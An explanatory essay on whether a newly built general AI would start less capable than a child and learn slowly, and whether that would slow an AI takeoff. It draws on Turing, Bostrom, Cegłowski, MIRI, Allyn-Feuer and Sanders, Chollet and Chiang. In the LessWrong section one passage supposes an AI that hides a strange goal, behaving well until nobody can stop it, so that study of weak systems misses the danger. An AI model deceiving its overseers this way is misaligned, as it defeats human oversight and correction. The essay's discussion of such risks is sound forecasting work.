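# Would a new AI start out less capable than a child, and would that slow an AI takeoff?

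## What does it mean to say that a new AI would begin below the level of a child?

A general AI is a machine that could do most of the mental work people do, unlike today's narrower programs, which might only play chess or sort photographs. Some forecasters expect such a machine to far surpass human ability within days of being built. Others expect this to take much longer, partly because they compare the machine to a child. People are born helpless and need years of care and schooling. By this comparison, the first general AI would presumably also know little, learn slowly and have few ways of acting on its surroundings, so everybody would have time to watch it develop.

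The climb is usually called takeoff. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term for the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, which is far beyond any human mind. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the book's chapter on the subject, he describes a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Many writers speak of hard and soft takeoff instead. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) says a hard takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days and a soft one perhaps many months or years, with no precise boundary between them. By that definition, Bostrom's moderate and slow takeoffs are both soft.

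The difference matters because a slower takeoff would give people more time to act. Sarma notes that a soft takeoff may allow people to step in if the early systems turn out to have design flaws. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, also argues that engineers could correct their safety methods before AI became much more powerful, and that institutions would have time to coordinate.

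A hard takeoff would need an engine, and the usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI improves AI and the improved AI makes the next improvement. Bostrom models the pace with a simple fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that anyone, human or machine, puts into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. While an AI is weak, human engineers supply nearly all the optimization power. The AI's gains in intelligence begin to speed up further gains only when it can do a good share of that work itself, which an AI with the mind of an infant could not do.

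### The argument in steps

The argument has no canonical version, and the people who make it stress different parts. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. A new general AI starts weak. When its makers first put it to work, it can do less than a child can.
2. It learns slowly, because it needs long experience of the world and of people.
3. It has poor connections to the world. It has no body, and it must go through people to get anything done.
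4. Therefore takeoff will be slow, or people will see it coming well in advance.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski comes closest to stating the idea in full in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb and posted on his website, Idle Words. The tone is comic, but he means the objections seriously. He points out that even the smartest human starts out as a crying baby and needs years to develop. He grants that an AI might develop faster than a child but doubts that anyone knows how much faster. He argues that its development would have to run on human timescales, because events in the real world unfold over seconds or longer and the first AI would have only humans to deal with. He also points out that more intelligent animals take longer to develop, and concludes that people would have to care for an AI like an infant for decades.

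The premise about poor connections comes from another part of the talk, where Cegłowski asks how Stephen Hawking would have got his cat into a carrier. A new AI, he says, would likewise have no body at first, so it would sit on a server and have to talk people into doing things. He presents this as a separate objection and never connects it to the one about childhood.

The premises are independent, because an AI could start weak and learn quickly, or start strong and hardly learn at all. Forecasters therefore need separate words for its starting level (what it can do when people first put it to work) and its data efficiency (how much it improves for a given amount of experience). Running speed, meaning how fast it thinks compared with a human doing the same mental work, is separate from both.

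The conclusion also makes two separate claims, that ability would grow slowly and that people would have warning because the takeoff would be "visible in advance." An AI could spend ten years at the level of a toddler, in full public view, and then improve very quickly. Sarma makes the related point that "takeoff" refers to the rate of change in the machines' intelligence, not to how much upheaval people notice around them. Whether either claim follows from a weak start is discussed later.

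### What "newborn" can mean

A "newborn" AI could mean at least three things, and how plausible the premises are depends heavily on which one someone means.

In one sense, a new AI is an untrained learning program. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers. Before training, those numbers are close to random and the network can do nothing useful. At that point it is well below the level of a child, and even below that of a newborn, which can cry and feed. Developers then put the network through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict large collections of text and other data. Training takes a great deal of compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI.

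Slow learning is plausible here too. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that has long hosted arguments about AI risk, explains that a learner has to build on what it already knows, so it needs a lot of data until it knows quite a bit. Intelligence can't replace that data. If someone mentions having three siblings, the first male and the second female, no intelligence could work out the sex of the third, because the sentence doesn't contain that information. Connecting an untrained network directly to the internet would make no difference, since the network would send out noise.

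So all the premises look reasonable for an untrained program. The trouble is that nobody puts an untrained program to work.

The first trained system, by contrast, is the general AI as it stands on the day its makers start using it. Its level on that day depends on how much they trained it beforehand. It might match a chimpanzee, a five-year-old or a competent adult, or it might be brilliant at some things and hopeless at others. We can't tell which just from the fact that it is new. For this system, the premises are open empirical claims, and checking them requires looking at how people build such systems.

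A new AI can also be a copy of a trained one. A trained AI is a file of numbers plus the program that runs it, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can start a second one. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, uses the term "fully-trained forks" for copies that start with everything the original has learned. The argument's premises are mostly false for such a copy. It is as able as the original from the start, although a copy of a chimp-level system is still only chimp-level. It does not repeat the original's education, but it may have to learn the particulars of a new job, at whatever pace its design allows, so it is more like a new employee than a newborn. It can also use any tool the original could use, once its operators give it the same access. The effect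 of copying on takeoff speed is the usual reply to the whole argument, and assessing it requires numbers.

A redesigned successor is hard to classify because it may resemble either a fresh copy or an untrained program. Cegłowski says believers in runaway self-improvement have to assume that an electronic mind could redesign itself and move into the new design without relearning everything on a human timescale. If it could not, each generation would need its own childhood, which would limit the pace of self-improvement. MIRI's reply gives an example of a change that preserves learning: an AI finds a way to do the arithmetic inside its neural network with less computation, patches itself, restarts and works faster. A new design that had to begin again from random numbers would lose that learning. The childhood argument is therefore much stronger if most improvements require the AI to learn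 from scratch.

### Turing's child machine

The comparison with a child comes from Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, who introduced it as a way to save time. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how to program a computer to pass for a human in conversation. He guessed that the job would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that some sixty workers might finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away, and he wanted a faster method. (Working every day at that rate, they would produce about 1.1 billion digits.)

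Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience, and that the initial state might be the easy part. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. He estimated, as a first approximation, that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, later estimated this work at some fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, less than 1% of the labour of programming the adult mind directly.

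The idea runs through Turing's other writing on the subject. In an earlier report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he proposed that the cortex of a human infant is an "unorganized machine", and described simple machines of that type and how they could be educated by rewards and punishments. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, held that education would in practice be essential to getting a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonably short time. He thus proposed childhood as a way to save time, whereas some people now cite it as a reason for delay.

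Turing's child machine is an untrained program, and it fits the premises only in part. It starts weak by design, but he left open how weak. One might make it as simple as possible, or build in a complete system of logical inference. His first guess was that its schooling would take as long as a human's. He knew that the parts of a computer worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated the difference as a margin of safety to cover losses of speed elsewhere and didn't use it to shorten the schooling. He also expected the first child machine to fail. Experimenters would have to try one, see how well it learned, and try another. He likened this process to evolution but expected it to be quicker, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a fix.

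Turing was not much worried about the machine's limited connections to the world. It would have no legs, so it could not go out to fill the coal scuttle. It might have no eyes, and other children would make fun of it at school. But Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, had shown that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. He was more concerned about how much information could get through. A pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so Turing wanted another channel that would carry orders in some language.

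Turing drew no conclusion about takeoff, but he came closest when he compared minds to an atomic pile. He thought most minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in return. A few are super-critical and respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could become super-critical too, but gave no argument that it would.

Hall discussed the child machine alongside runaway growth, but he raised the worry that a machine might stop learning, whereas the argument from childhood is that it would learn slowly. Researchers had tried for half a century to build programs that learn and improve themselves, and the programs kept stalling at a disappointingly low level. Many in the field had concluded that the idea of unlimited self-improvement was mistaken in principle, and they called it the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall distinguished a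 limit on what a machine can ever learn from the speed of its processor. He compared an open-ended learner to a growing animal, which takes nibbles when small and gulps when large, though the small one could eat all the same food given enough time. He favoured the view that open-ended learning is possible, mainly because he could see no upper bound on what the scientific community as a whole can learn, and thought that anyone able to build a human-level machine could build one that imitates that community.

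### Two versions from LessWrong

Later discussion on LessWrong moved from the untrained program to the first trained system. *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, posted on the forum by January 2014, claimed that the first human-level AIs were unlikely to undergo an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement). It gave three reasons. First, brains have so much computing power that the first AIs would probably think slowly. Second, being able to read its own source code doesn't enable an AI to improve it, just as people can buy a readout of their own DNA but nobody has used one to become a genius. Third, self-improvement is unlike compound interest, because one good idea today doesn't guarantee another tomorrow and the easy ideas are found first.

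Despite the title, the user grants the AI human-level ability and argues only about its speed and prospects. A commenter supplied the premise that AI would start out weak, calling it "borderline tautological" if AI kept advancing by increments as it had for decades. The commenter argued that the first general AIs would be significantly dumber than humans, because it was hard to imagine anyone building a superhuman AI before a chimp-level one. The commenter took this to rule out an intelligence explosion over a weekend, and expected one to take years and probably decades.

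The same thread contains an early argument over whether danger would be visible in advance. One side held that people could study AIs while they were still dumb enough to stop, and would notice if one had acquired a strange goal such as filling the world with smiley faces. The other side answered that an AI with such a goal would behave well until nobody could stop it. The first side replied that an AI as smart as a chimp or a dog couldn't plan that far ahead. The other side agreed, but said the flaw might then not show at all. A dog that loved smiles would repeat whatever had made its owner smile before, and the owner might be tempted to make it smarter. On this view, a weak AI is harmless, but studying it wouldn't reveal the danger because it hasn't yet thought of the harmful way to pursue its goal.

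Users in the thread also disagreed about what counts as "human-level". The user who made the claim expected to see human-level thought running a hundred times slower than a person's. Another would not call thought human-level even at a fifth of human speed, since one could hardly hold a conversation with such a system.

A LessWrong user later took the comparison to a child literally in one of two contrasting stories. In the first story, a hacker in a basement writes a self-improving program that conquers the world in ten minutes. In the second, Google spends five arduous years training the first human-level AI, and when training ends it has roughly the intelligence of a five-year-old. Its first public words are a request to watch a cartoon. A few years later, anyone can use an assistant with human-level intelligence on a phone, and hardly anyone is shocked, because phones have had some kind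 of assistant for years.

Another user accepted that the AI would start at the level of a five-year-old but expected it to advance much faster. In this user's scenario, Google's engineers have raised the system to slightly above the human average after six months. After two more weeks of adjustments it is brilliant and publishes several new results in AI research a day, and within another two weeks it is building its own hardware. The first user still expected the change to take years. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about running speed. The second user assumed a machine that thinks 500 times as fast as a person, while the first assumed one that thinks at about human speed, runs on equipment costing more than $10 million, and gets faster only as computer chips do.

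## Why might the first general AI be slow to learn?

People who expect the first general AI to learn slowly give different reasons. It might think slowly because it needs more computing power than anyone can give it. It might think quickly but have to wait for real-world results to learn whether it was right. Or it might lack what a child gets from a body, from teachers and from growing up among people. Engineers could solve any one of these problems without solving the others.

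### Forty minutes for one second

The hardware argument starts from the size of the brain. The LessWrong post *The first AI probably won't be very smart* said the brain has about 86 billion neurons (nerve cells) with trillions of connections, and argued that nobody would simulate one efficiently for a long time unless there was some shortcut to intelligence. It linked to a news story about one of the world's largest computers, which had needed 40 minutes (2,400 seconds) to simulate one second of brain activity. The post inferred that such an AI would think 2,400 times slower than a person. At that speed, one day's thinking would take more than six years.

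The machine was K, a Japanese supercomputer. According to io9's *This computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity*, it had 82,944 processors, performed about 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second and drew as much power as 10,000 suburban homes.

But the network K simulated was much smaller than a human brain. The Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), which took part in the project, reports that the network had 1.73 billion nerve cells and 10.4 trillion synapses (the connections between cells). That is about the size of a small monkey's brain. It is 1% of the human network by OIST's count, or 2% using the LessWrong user's figure of 86 billion neurons. The 2,400-fold slowdown is therefore, if anything, too low an estimate for a human brain. If computation grows in proportion to the number of cells, K would have run a full-sized network 120,000 to 240,000 times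 slower than real time, assuming it had enough memory.

However, the network couldn't have thought at any speed, because the researchers had connected its cells at random. The cells fired about as often as real ones, averaging 4.4 times a second, but random wiring holds no memories or skills. The team wanted to find the limits of its simulation software and of K, and it beat the previous record by 6% in cells and 16% in synapses. The figure of 2,400 therefore reflects the computation needed to model many cells in detail, and we can learn very little from it about how fast an AI would think.

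A commenter on the LessWrong post explained that simulating a brain takes much more processing power than running the same algorithms directly, just as simulating a computer chip at the level of its silicon takes far more work than running a program on the chip. The brain's algorithms are probably not the most efficient either. Another commenter pointed out that people need minutes to multiply 3,967,274 by 18,574,819, despite all their neurons.

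The original poster reasonably answered that nobody understood the brain's algorithms, so nobody knew how much computing power a machine would need to run them. The programs that looked intelligent at the time, such as the chess player Deep Blue and the quiz player Watson, all needed massive computing power. Someone else predicted that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would double the AI's speed within 18 months anyway. The poster replied that chips were gaining more cores (processing units that work in parallel), not faster ones. Others thought this hardly mattered, since the brain also does many things in parallel.

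A better version of the hardware argument doesn't need the simulation. One commenter argued that the makers of the first human-level AI would probably have used all their machines' speed just to reach human level, so they would have none left to make it faster. Brian Tomasik took a similar view in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), after a friend persuaded him that computing power was a severe limit on human-level minds. He wrote that even someone with a theoretically perfect learning algorithm would need lots of hardware, crude approximations, or most likely both. His example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learner that would require an astronomical amount of computation. He had also found in his own work that algorithms matter less than the data used to train them. He reasoned that if much of the improvement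 comes from data, it is limited by hardware, which generally grows steadily.

The strength of this version depends on how much computing a human-level AI would need, and estimates vary enormously. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that the human brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, and that a machine to match it might have cost about $1 million an hour to run in 2023. By that estimate, K was at least 10,000 times too slow. But they are very unsure whether an AI would need as much computing as a brain, and give an 80% chance that it would need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing and ten thousand times as much. At the bottom of that range, K alone would have been enough, and at the top it would take a billion Ks. On these numbers, it is quite possible that the first general AI would think slowly,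 and also quite possible that it would think much faster than we do.

### The soufflé problem

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders think an AI could take decades to learn most jobs even if its hardware is fast enough. When they wrote, Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They were entering a forecasting contest whose judges had asked about AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable work, at roughly human cost or less. They call this transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) and set the price at $25 an hour.

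They list ten things that must all happen by 2043, estimate the chance of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. They put the chance of inventing the necessary algorithms at 60%. They treat finding a way for AIs to learn faster than humans as a separate step, and put its chance at 40%.

One argument is that people learn almost everything important by trying something, seeing the result and adjusting before they try again, which takes 20 to 30 years for complex skilled work. A faster computer may learn more from each result, but it can't make the next result arrive sooner. For example, an AI chef that baked a hundred soufflés one at a time, refining its technique after each, would take as long as a human chef.

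A machine that thinks instantly would save only the time a human spends thinking. If each soufflé takes 50 minutes to make and 10 minutes to think over, a human needs 100 hours for a hundred soufflés, and the machine needs about 83.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that some learning can happen in parallel. An AI could use a hundred ovens to test a hundred ratios of egg to flour at once. Parallel learning works poorly when each attempt depends on the result of the last, or when the lesson comes from a person, such as a manager explaining how to restock the shelves.

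They contrast chess with driving. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played 44 million games in nine hours, because a move on a computer costs almost nothing and a simple rule decides who has won. With that many games, it could learn very little from each game and still overtake everyone. By their account, Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, had worked for 14 years without reaching human-level driving, partly because real driving experience is slow and expensive to collect.

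"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" considers a machine, built by 2043, that learns exactly as well as a human. If it had to learn as humans do, it would need about 30 years of training, and the first AI chemists and lawyers would arrive in about 2073.

The paper describes three ways around this. Developers could build realistic simulations of jobs and let AIs practise in them. They could record huge amounts of human activity, with cameras or even sensors on people's bodies, and train AIs on the recordings. Or they could have many AIs practise at once and pool what they learn in a single shared model, although this wastes effort because many AIs would repeat the same mistake before the model changed. The paper expresses doubt that any of this would work quickly for every job in a modern economy. Building a realistic simulation requires an accurate model of reality, which is much of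 what the AI needs to learn. The precedent for learning from recordings is also poor, since programs that learned board games by playing themselves had beaten programs trained on the best collections of human games. The paper says its 40% estimate may be too high.

Their reasoning is more convincing than their probability for fast learning, which is a judgement that no calculation supports. Even if fast learning were certain, their forecast would rise only from 0.4% to 1%, because it multiplies ten probabilities and the other nine things would still have to happen. The only one they rate as less likely than fast learning is getting the cost of running the AI below $25 an hour, which they put at 16%.

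Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also set a much higher bar than the childhood argument needs. By their definition, an AI that is as intelligent as a person and writes well-cited scientific papers doesn't count if it is too expensive. But an AI could affect the pace of AI research before it mastered nearly every job. They give summer camp counsellor as an example of a job that would be especially hard to train an AI for, because there is so little data, but an AI that couldn't do that job could still write excellent code.

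The forecast runs to 2043, so it is still unsettled. Since 2023, developers have worked hard on two of the possible ways around slow learning. They have trained models on ever larger collections of recorded human work, and had them practise on problems in mathematics and programming, where software can often check an answer in seconds. Fast checking makes those subjects more like chess, but it does little for skills whose results take weeks to appear or depend on how people react. Waymo, meanwhile, has extended its driverless taxi service to several American cities. Driving proved learnable, but it took well over a decade, which fits the paper's account of why it was hard.

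### Brains in jars and octopuses

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine raising a child strapped to a chair, who can see, hear and taste whatever its keepers provide but can never act or deal with other people. They think it would be hard to find any mixture of films, sounds and flavours that would produce someone who could then get up, walk away, speak, write and go to college, because humans don't learn that way.

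François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, had already made a broader argument along these lines in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, an essay dated 27 November 2017. In the summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argues that a brain is one piece of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, most human intelligence sits in our civilization rather than in our heads, and our environment currently limits us, so a better brain by itself would not get very far.

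Two of his examples bear on childhood. He doubts that a newly made human brain, put into the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days. The brain comes with expectations about hands, a mouth and eyes on a moving head, and it needs those expectations to take control of a body. He also discusses feral children, who grow up in the wild without human company. He says that they don't develop human intelligence and can no longer learn language when they return.

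MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) came out nine days later. It answers the octopus example with a piece of elementary probability. Suppose you know nothing about a coin, and you have seen it land heads M times and tails N times. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of heads on the next throw:

chance of heads = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at one half before any throws, and at five sixths after four heads in a row. Suppose a second, fixed rule always puts it at 73%. If the coin does land heads 73% of the time, the fixed rule is right from the start, but Laplace's rule becomes nearly as accurate within a couple of hundred throws. For any other coin, the fixed rule is always wrong.

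MIRI says the part of the brain that controls movement might be like the rigid learner that always predicts 73% heads, in which case it could never learn to control an octopus's body. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with a head start, as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That learner would also start at 73%, but it would revise its estimate as it saw more throws. After a thousand throws of a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time, its estimate would be 13%, while a learner with no head start would be at 7%. Built-in expectations can thus make a learner slow in an unfamiliar world without making it incapable. We don't know which kind of learner the human movement system is, but MIRI doubts that it matters much, since people can use the rest of their intelligence to control machines their ancestors never used, such as cars and aircraft.

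The coin example also helps answer another part of Chollet's case, the "no free lunch" theorem. According to this theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing when you average over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was annoyed by Chollet's essay but found some valuable criticisms in it, thought the theorem too trivial to support any useful conclusion about the limits of AI. MIRI objects that we face only the problems of a world where the past resembles the future, and that in such a world some learners are far more general than others.

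MIRI says Chollet's argument about feral children rests on a misreading of evolution. Human children have always grown up around other humans, so their brains could safely evolve to depend on that company. The visual cortex likewise needs light during childhood to develop properly. If a tenth of our ancestors had grown up in the dark, it might well have evolved to develop without light. A child's need for company therefore doesn't show that every intelligent system has the same need, since engineers can use designs that evolution never produced, just as they build with steel although no animal has steel bones.

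This seems right as far as it goes. It also weakens Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument that we are unlikely to do much better than the length of human childhood because evolution has pushed hard to shorten it. An engineer doesn't have to start from a primate or wait for one to grow.

### Learning a culture from its records

If human ability depends so heavily on culture, a machine could perhaps absorb that culture directly. MIRI illustrates this with the board game Go. Human masters learn it as children from stronger players and from a vast record of past games. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on the recorded games, without lessons from stronger players. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch by playing against itself, without any human games, and within three days it was far better than any human.

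Chollet could reply that Go is a small, closed world. MIRI anticipates this and asks why the rest of knowledge should be different, since human civilization also taught itself, with no aliens to learn from. That is a good answer to the claim that a learner must have teachers, but a much weaker one to the soufflé problem. Civilization had to wait for harvests, wars and generations to pass in order to learn from them, and nobody has a simulator that can replay them in three days.

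Like the child in the chair, a language model goes through pretraining without acting on anything, yet it learns more from text than the child's example might suggest. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders credited such models with impressive recall and creativity, although they called them "woefully unreliable". Passive input is therefore enough to learn a good deal about how to write, but walking has been harder to learn. The DeepMind walking robots they discuss still tripped regularly on flat ground after extensive practice in a detailed simulation.

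People also never write down much of what they know. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite radiology as a warning. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, because it would get much more experience. Seven years later, American regulators had approved about 200 algorithms, and there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists.

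Kevin Fischer, who had won one of the earliest approvals for such a system, gave several reasons. Radiologists have a three-dimensional mental model of the brain, and they can recognise a rare condition after seeing it once. They also spend much of their time explaining findings to other doctors, in clinics that all work differently. The scans are locked away in separate hospitals. Better algorithms might fix the trouble with rare conditions, but someone still has to obtain the records that hospitals won't share and document the habits that nobody has written down.

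### Ted Chiang's digital children

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that upbringing involves more than information. In a Financial Times interview that Adelaide Fan Review's *Chiang* (2023) passes on, he said it would be a mistake to think that teaching a child is just "adjusting the weights in a network". (Weights are the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns.)

In Chiang's (2017) story *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, two people spend years raising "digients", digital creatures that live in virtual worlds and learn roughly as children do. Researchers leave copies of digients that can read on private islands with libraries of text, and run the islands at high speed, hoping to grow a civilization. The digients keep up their lessons for a while out of habit, but every group goes feral, turning everything into a toy and losing the skills it had. Derek, one of the two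 people raising digients, concludes that a mind needs other minds to cultivate it.

Ana, the other main character, tries to interest a company in her digients and realises that everything it wants from them, including common sense and judgement, came from the years she spent with them. She concludes that you have to spend 20 years to get the common sense that comes from 20 years in the world. In her words, experience is "algorithmically incompressible", meaning that no shorter procedure gives the same result. James Yeh, who interviewed Chiang for The Believer, attributes a similar idea to him, that it takes at least 20 years of steady effort to make a useful person.

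Chiang's novella states the view carefully and includes a hard case for it, but it can't be evidence, since he decides how the experiments turn out. In the story, a rival company breeds digients that need very little human attention. Most are failures, but a few will happily study with tutoring software at high speed, and they beat the lovingly raised ones at mathematics. They are also obsessive. One type wants only to solve puzzles. Another makes an excellent personal assistant but pines for its original owner, and its trainer needs several years to raise a version that will work for anybody. In the story, then, a machine can learn a narrow skill quickly, but it takes decades to develop judgement that people would trust in an unfamiliar situation.

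It is doubtful that experience is incompressible, and one of Chiang's own essays gives a reason. In a passage from *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* quoted by the Brain Networks Laboratory (2021), he argues that self-improvement happens in civilizations rather than in individuals, as people invent mental tools, such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates, and use them to invent better ones. A teenager can learn to use Cartesian coordinates in a few lessons, without reliving the centuries of mathematics behind them. Teaching often works by compressing other people's experience. Perhaps nobody can compress the experience of being lied to, which is one of the things Ana has in mind, but it isn't obvious how much of a chemist's or a programmer's ability depends on it.

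Ana also concedes that once a digient has had its 20 years, anyone with a snapshot of it can copy the result, which isn't possible with a human child.

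## How far can copying and running faster make up for slow learning?

Ana's point about snapshots is part of the usual reply to the childhood argument. People can copy software and run it faster than a brain works, so a machine might get through a long education quickly, and only one machine would need to. This reply combines three mechanisms: developers can run one learner faster, have many copies learn at the same time and pool the lessons, or copy one learner after it has finished.

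### Copying a finished learner

People can speed up and pool their learning to a modest degree. A bright student may get through a syllabus in half the usual time, and a research group can divide up its experiments and compare results. But people can't copy what they have learned into another brain. A chemist's knowledge lies in the connections between her nerve cells. No instrument can read all those connections, and no other brain has matching cells to receive them. She has to teach through words and demonstrations, and each student then spends years rebuilding what she knows.

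A neural network's knowledge is stored in a file, which takes no longer to copy than any other file of that size. A country that wants 500,000 chemists has to raise and school each of them for 20 years, which adds up to ten million years. If an AI learned no faster than a person and also needed 20 years, its owners could train it once and then start 500,000 copies, for an average of about 21 minutes of training per chemist.

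Copying doesn't make the first AI chemist arrive any sooner, so it would leave Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's date of 2073 unchanged. After that, the supply of chemists depends on computers instead of schools. The copies also start with all the original's mistakes.

Exact copying only works while the design stays the same. Cegłowski doubted that an electronic mind could move into a new design without relearning everything. OpenAI faced a small version of this problem when it trained a program called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the training, which ran from June 2018 to April 2019, when the program beat the world champions. During those ten months, the developers kept changing the network and what it could see and do, and the game's publisher kept changing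 the rules. Each time, the team altered the old network to fit the new design while keeping its skill, then continued training. They called this "surgery" and did it more than twenty times.

The team later trained a new network, called Rerun, using only the final design, which took two months. If they had retrained from scratch after each of twenty changes, the project would have lasted 40 months instead of 10, although they admit that in practice they would have made fewer changes. One new version of the game arrived eight days before the championship match, which left no time to retrain from scratch.

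But Rerun used about a fifth as much computing as OpenAI Five and won over 98% of its games against the final version, which had levelled off at a lower skill. So developers can carry learning over to a redesigned successor, but the successor may do better in the end if it is trained from scratch. Cegłowski's objection is therefore partly right, though in this case the second training was much shorter than the first because the developers already knew what worked.

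### Running one learner faster

Suppose a learner needs E years of experience to reach some level. It runs at s times human speed, and a share r of its experience has to happen at the world's own pace, because bread has to rise or a customer has to answer. If the learner does everything in sequence, the time it needs is:

T = E[(1 − r)/s + r]

The first term in the brackets covers what a faster computer can speed up, and the second covers the waiting. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. The soufflé chef spends 50 minutes making the soufflé for every 10 minutes thinking, so r is five sixths.

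For an education of 20 years, the formula gives these times:

| Running speed | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 2 years | 2.2 years | 3.8 years | 11 years |
| 100 times human | 0.2 years | 0.4 years | 2.2 years | 10.1 years |
| 1,000 times human | 1 week | 0.2 years | 2 years | 10 years |
| 1,000,000 times human | 11 minutes | 0.2 years | 2 years | 10 years |

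If none of its experience has to happen in real time, a machine running at 100 times human speed finishes in ten weeks. If only a tenth does, the machine needs more than two years, almost all of it spent waiting. With that same tenth in real time, running at nine times human speed already brings the total down to four years, and no increase in speed can bring it below two.

Much of the disagreement about whether an AI would need a long childhood is about r, the share of learning time that running faster can't shorten. Cegłowski's claim that an AI would have to develop on human timescales implies that r is close to 1, while the reply that software runs faster assumes that r is close to 0. Both can be right about different skills, since r is tiny for chess and large for running a business.

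The formula probably overestimates how long a fast thinker would take to learn, because it assumes that E stays the same whatever the speed. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast as a chef could do the equivalent of three and a half days of thinking about the previous soufflé during the 50 minutes of baking, and might then need fewer soufflés. How many fewer depends on how much there is to learn from a single soufflé.

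An AI could also think more slowly than a person. The LessWrong user who expected the first human-level AI to think a hundred times slower implied that it would need 2,000 years for a 20-year education. The user who expected Google's child-level AI to improve within months argued from this that the first human-level AI must already run fast, since otherwise its makers couldn't have trained it.

The argument assumes that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months. Developers with a fixed budget who want to do the most computing by a given date should then buy their machine about two years beforehand. A machine bought much earlier would be obsolete, and one bought much later would have too little time to run. (The exact optimum is 18 months divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or 26 months.) An AI that the developers' hardware can only just train will therefore have trained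 for about two years. If it needed 20 subjective years (years as the learner experiences them), it must have run at 10 times human speed. If the developers also had to try 100 versions to find one that worked, the same hardware could run that version at 1,000 times human speed.

The other user objected that a three-year-old doesn't take 20 subjective years to train, and that even a 20-year-old has spent much of that time sleeping or watching television. Both points lower the estimate. In that user's story, Google takes five years to train an AI to the level of a five-year-old, which by the same arithmetic implies ordinary human speed.

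A bigger problem with the 10-times argument is that it assumes a single learner went through those years one after another. OpenAI (2019), in *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions*, reported that its program had experienced about 45,000 years of play in ten months. By the reasoning above, it must have played 54,000 times as fast as a person, but Berner and colleagues explain that the training games ran at about half normal speed, because the machines could then play slightly more than twice as many of them at once. The argument does establish that hardware able to supply 20 years of experience in two years can go on producing ten years of thought per year, which might be one mind at 10 times human speed or ten minds at human speed.

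Much higher speeds are conceivable. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, cite Bostrom's claim that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a human, which would give it more than 2,700 years of mental work in a day. They also report the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks. In the formula, the dog's E is infinite, so dividing it by a million doesn't help. Everitt and colleagues think Walsh's arguments are far from conclusive, and reply to this one that an AI might also have better ways of representing problems. That may be true, but the AI would then be smarter for a reason other than speed.

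A child is a harder case than a dog, because a child can learn chess. In another online discussion of takeoff, a commenter imagined uploading their 12-year-old self to a computer, copying it, and having the copies study the whole internet for 1,000 subjective years without ageing. That would take ten years at 100 times human speed, and less than nine hours at a million times. The commenter thought the copies would probably still not have much to contribute. The commenter also thought that copies of their 19-year-old self would most likely fail, but had some chance of producing something extremely useful.

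The commenter argued that a learner must be able to tell good ideas from bad ones. This ability helps it choose better reading, which in turn improves its next choice. Without it, the learner will fill a thousand years with half-understood nonsense. The copies also need enough maturity to share out the work sensibly and to notice when their plan has stopped working. The commenter suspected that these abilities might arrive together, so that a small difference in ability around some threshold would determine whether learners flourished or wasted the thousand years.

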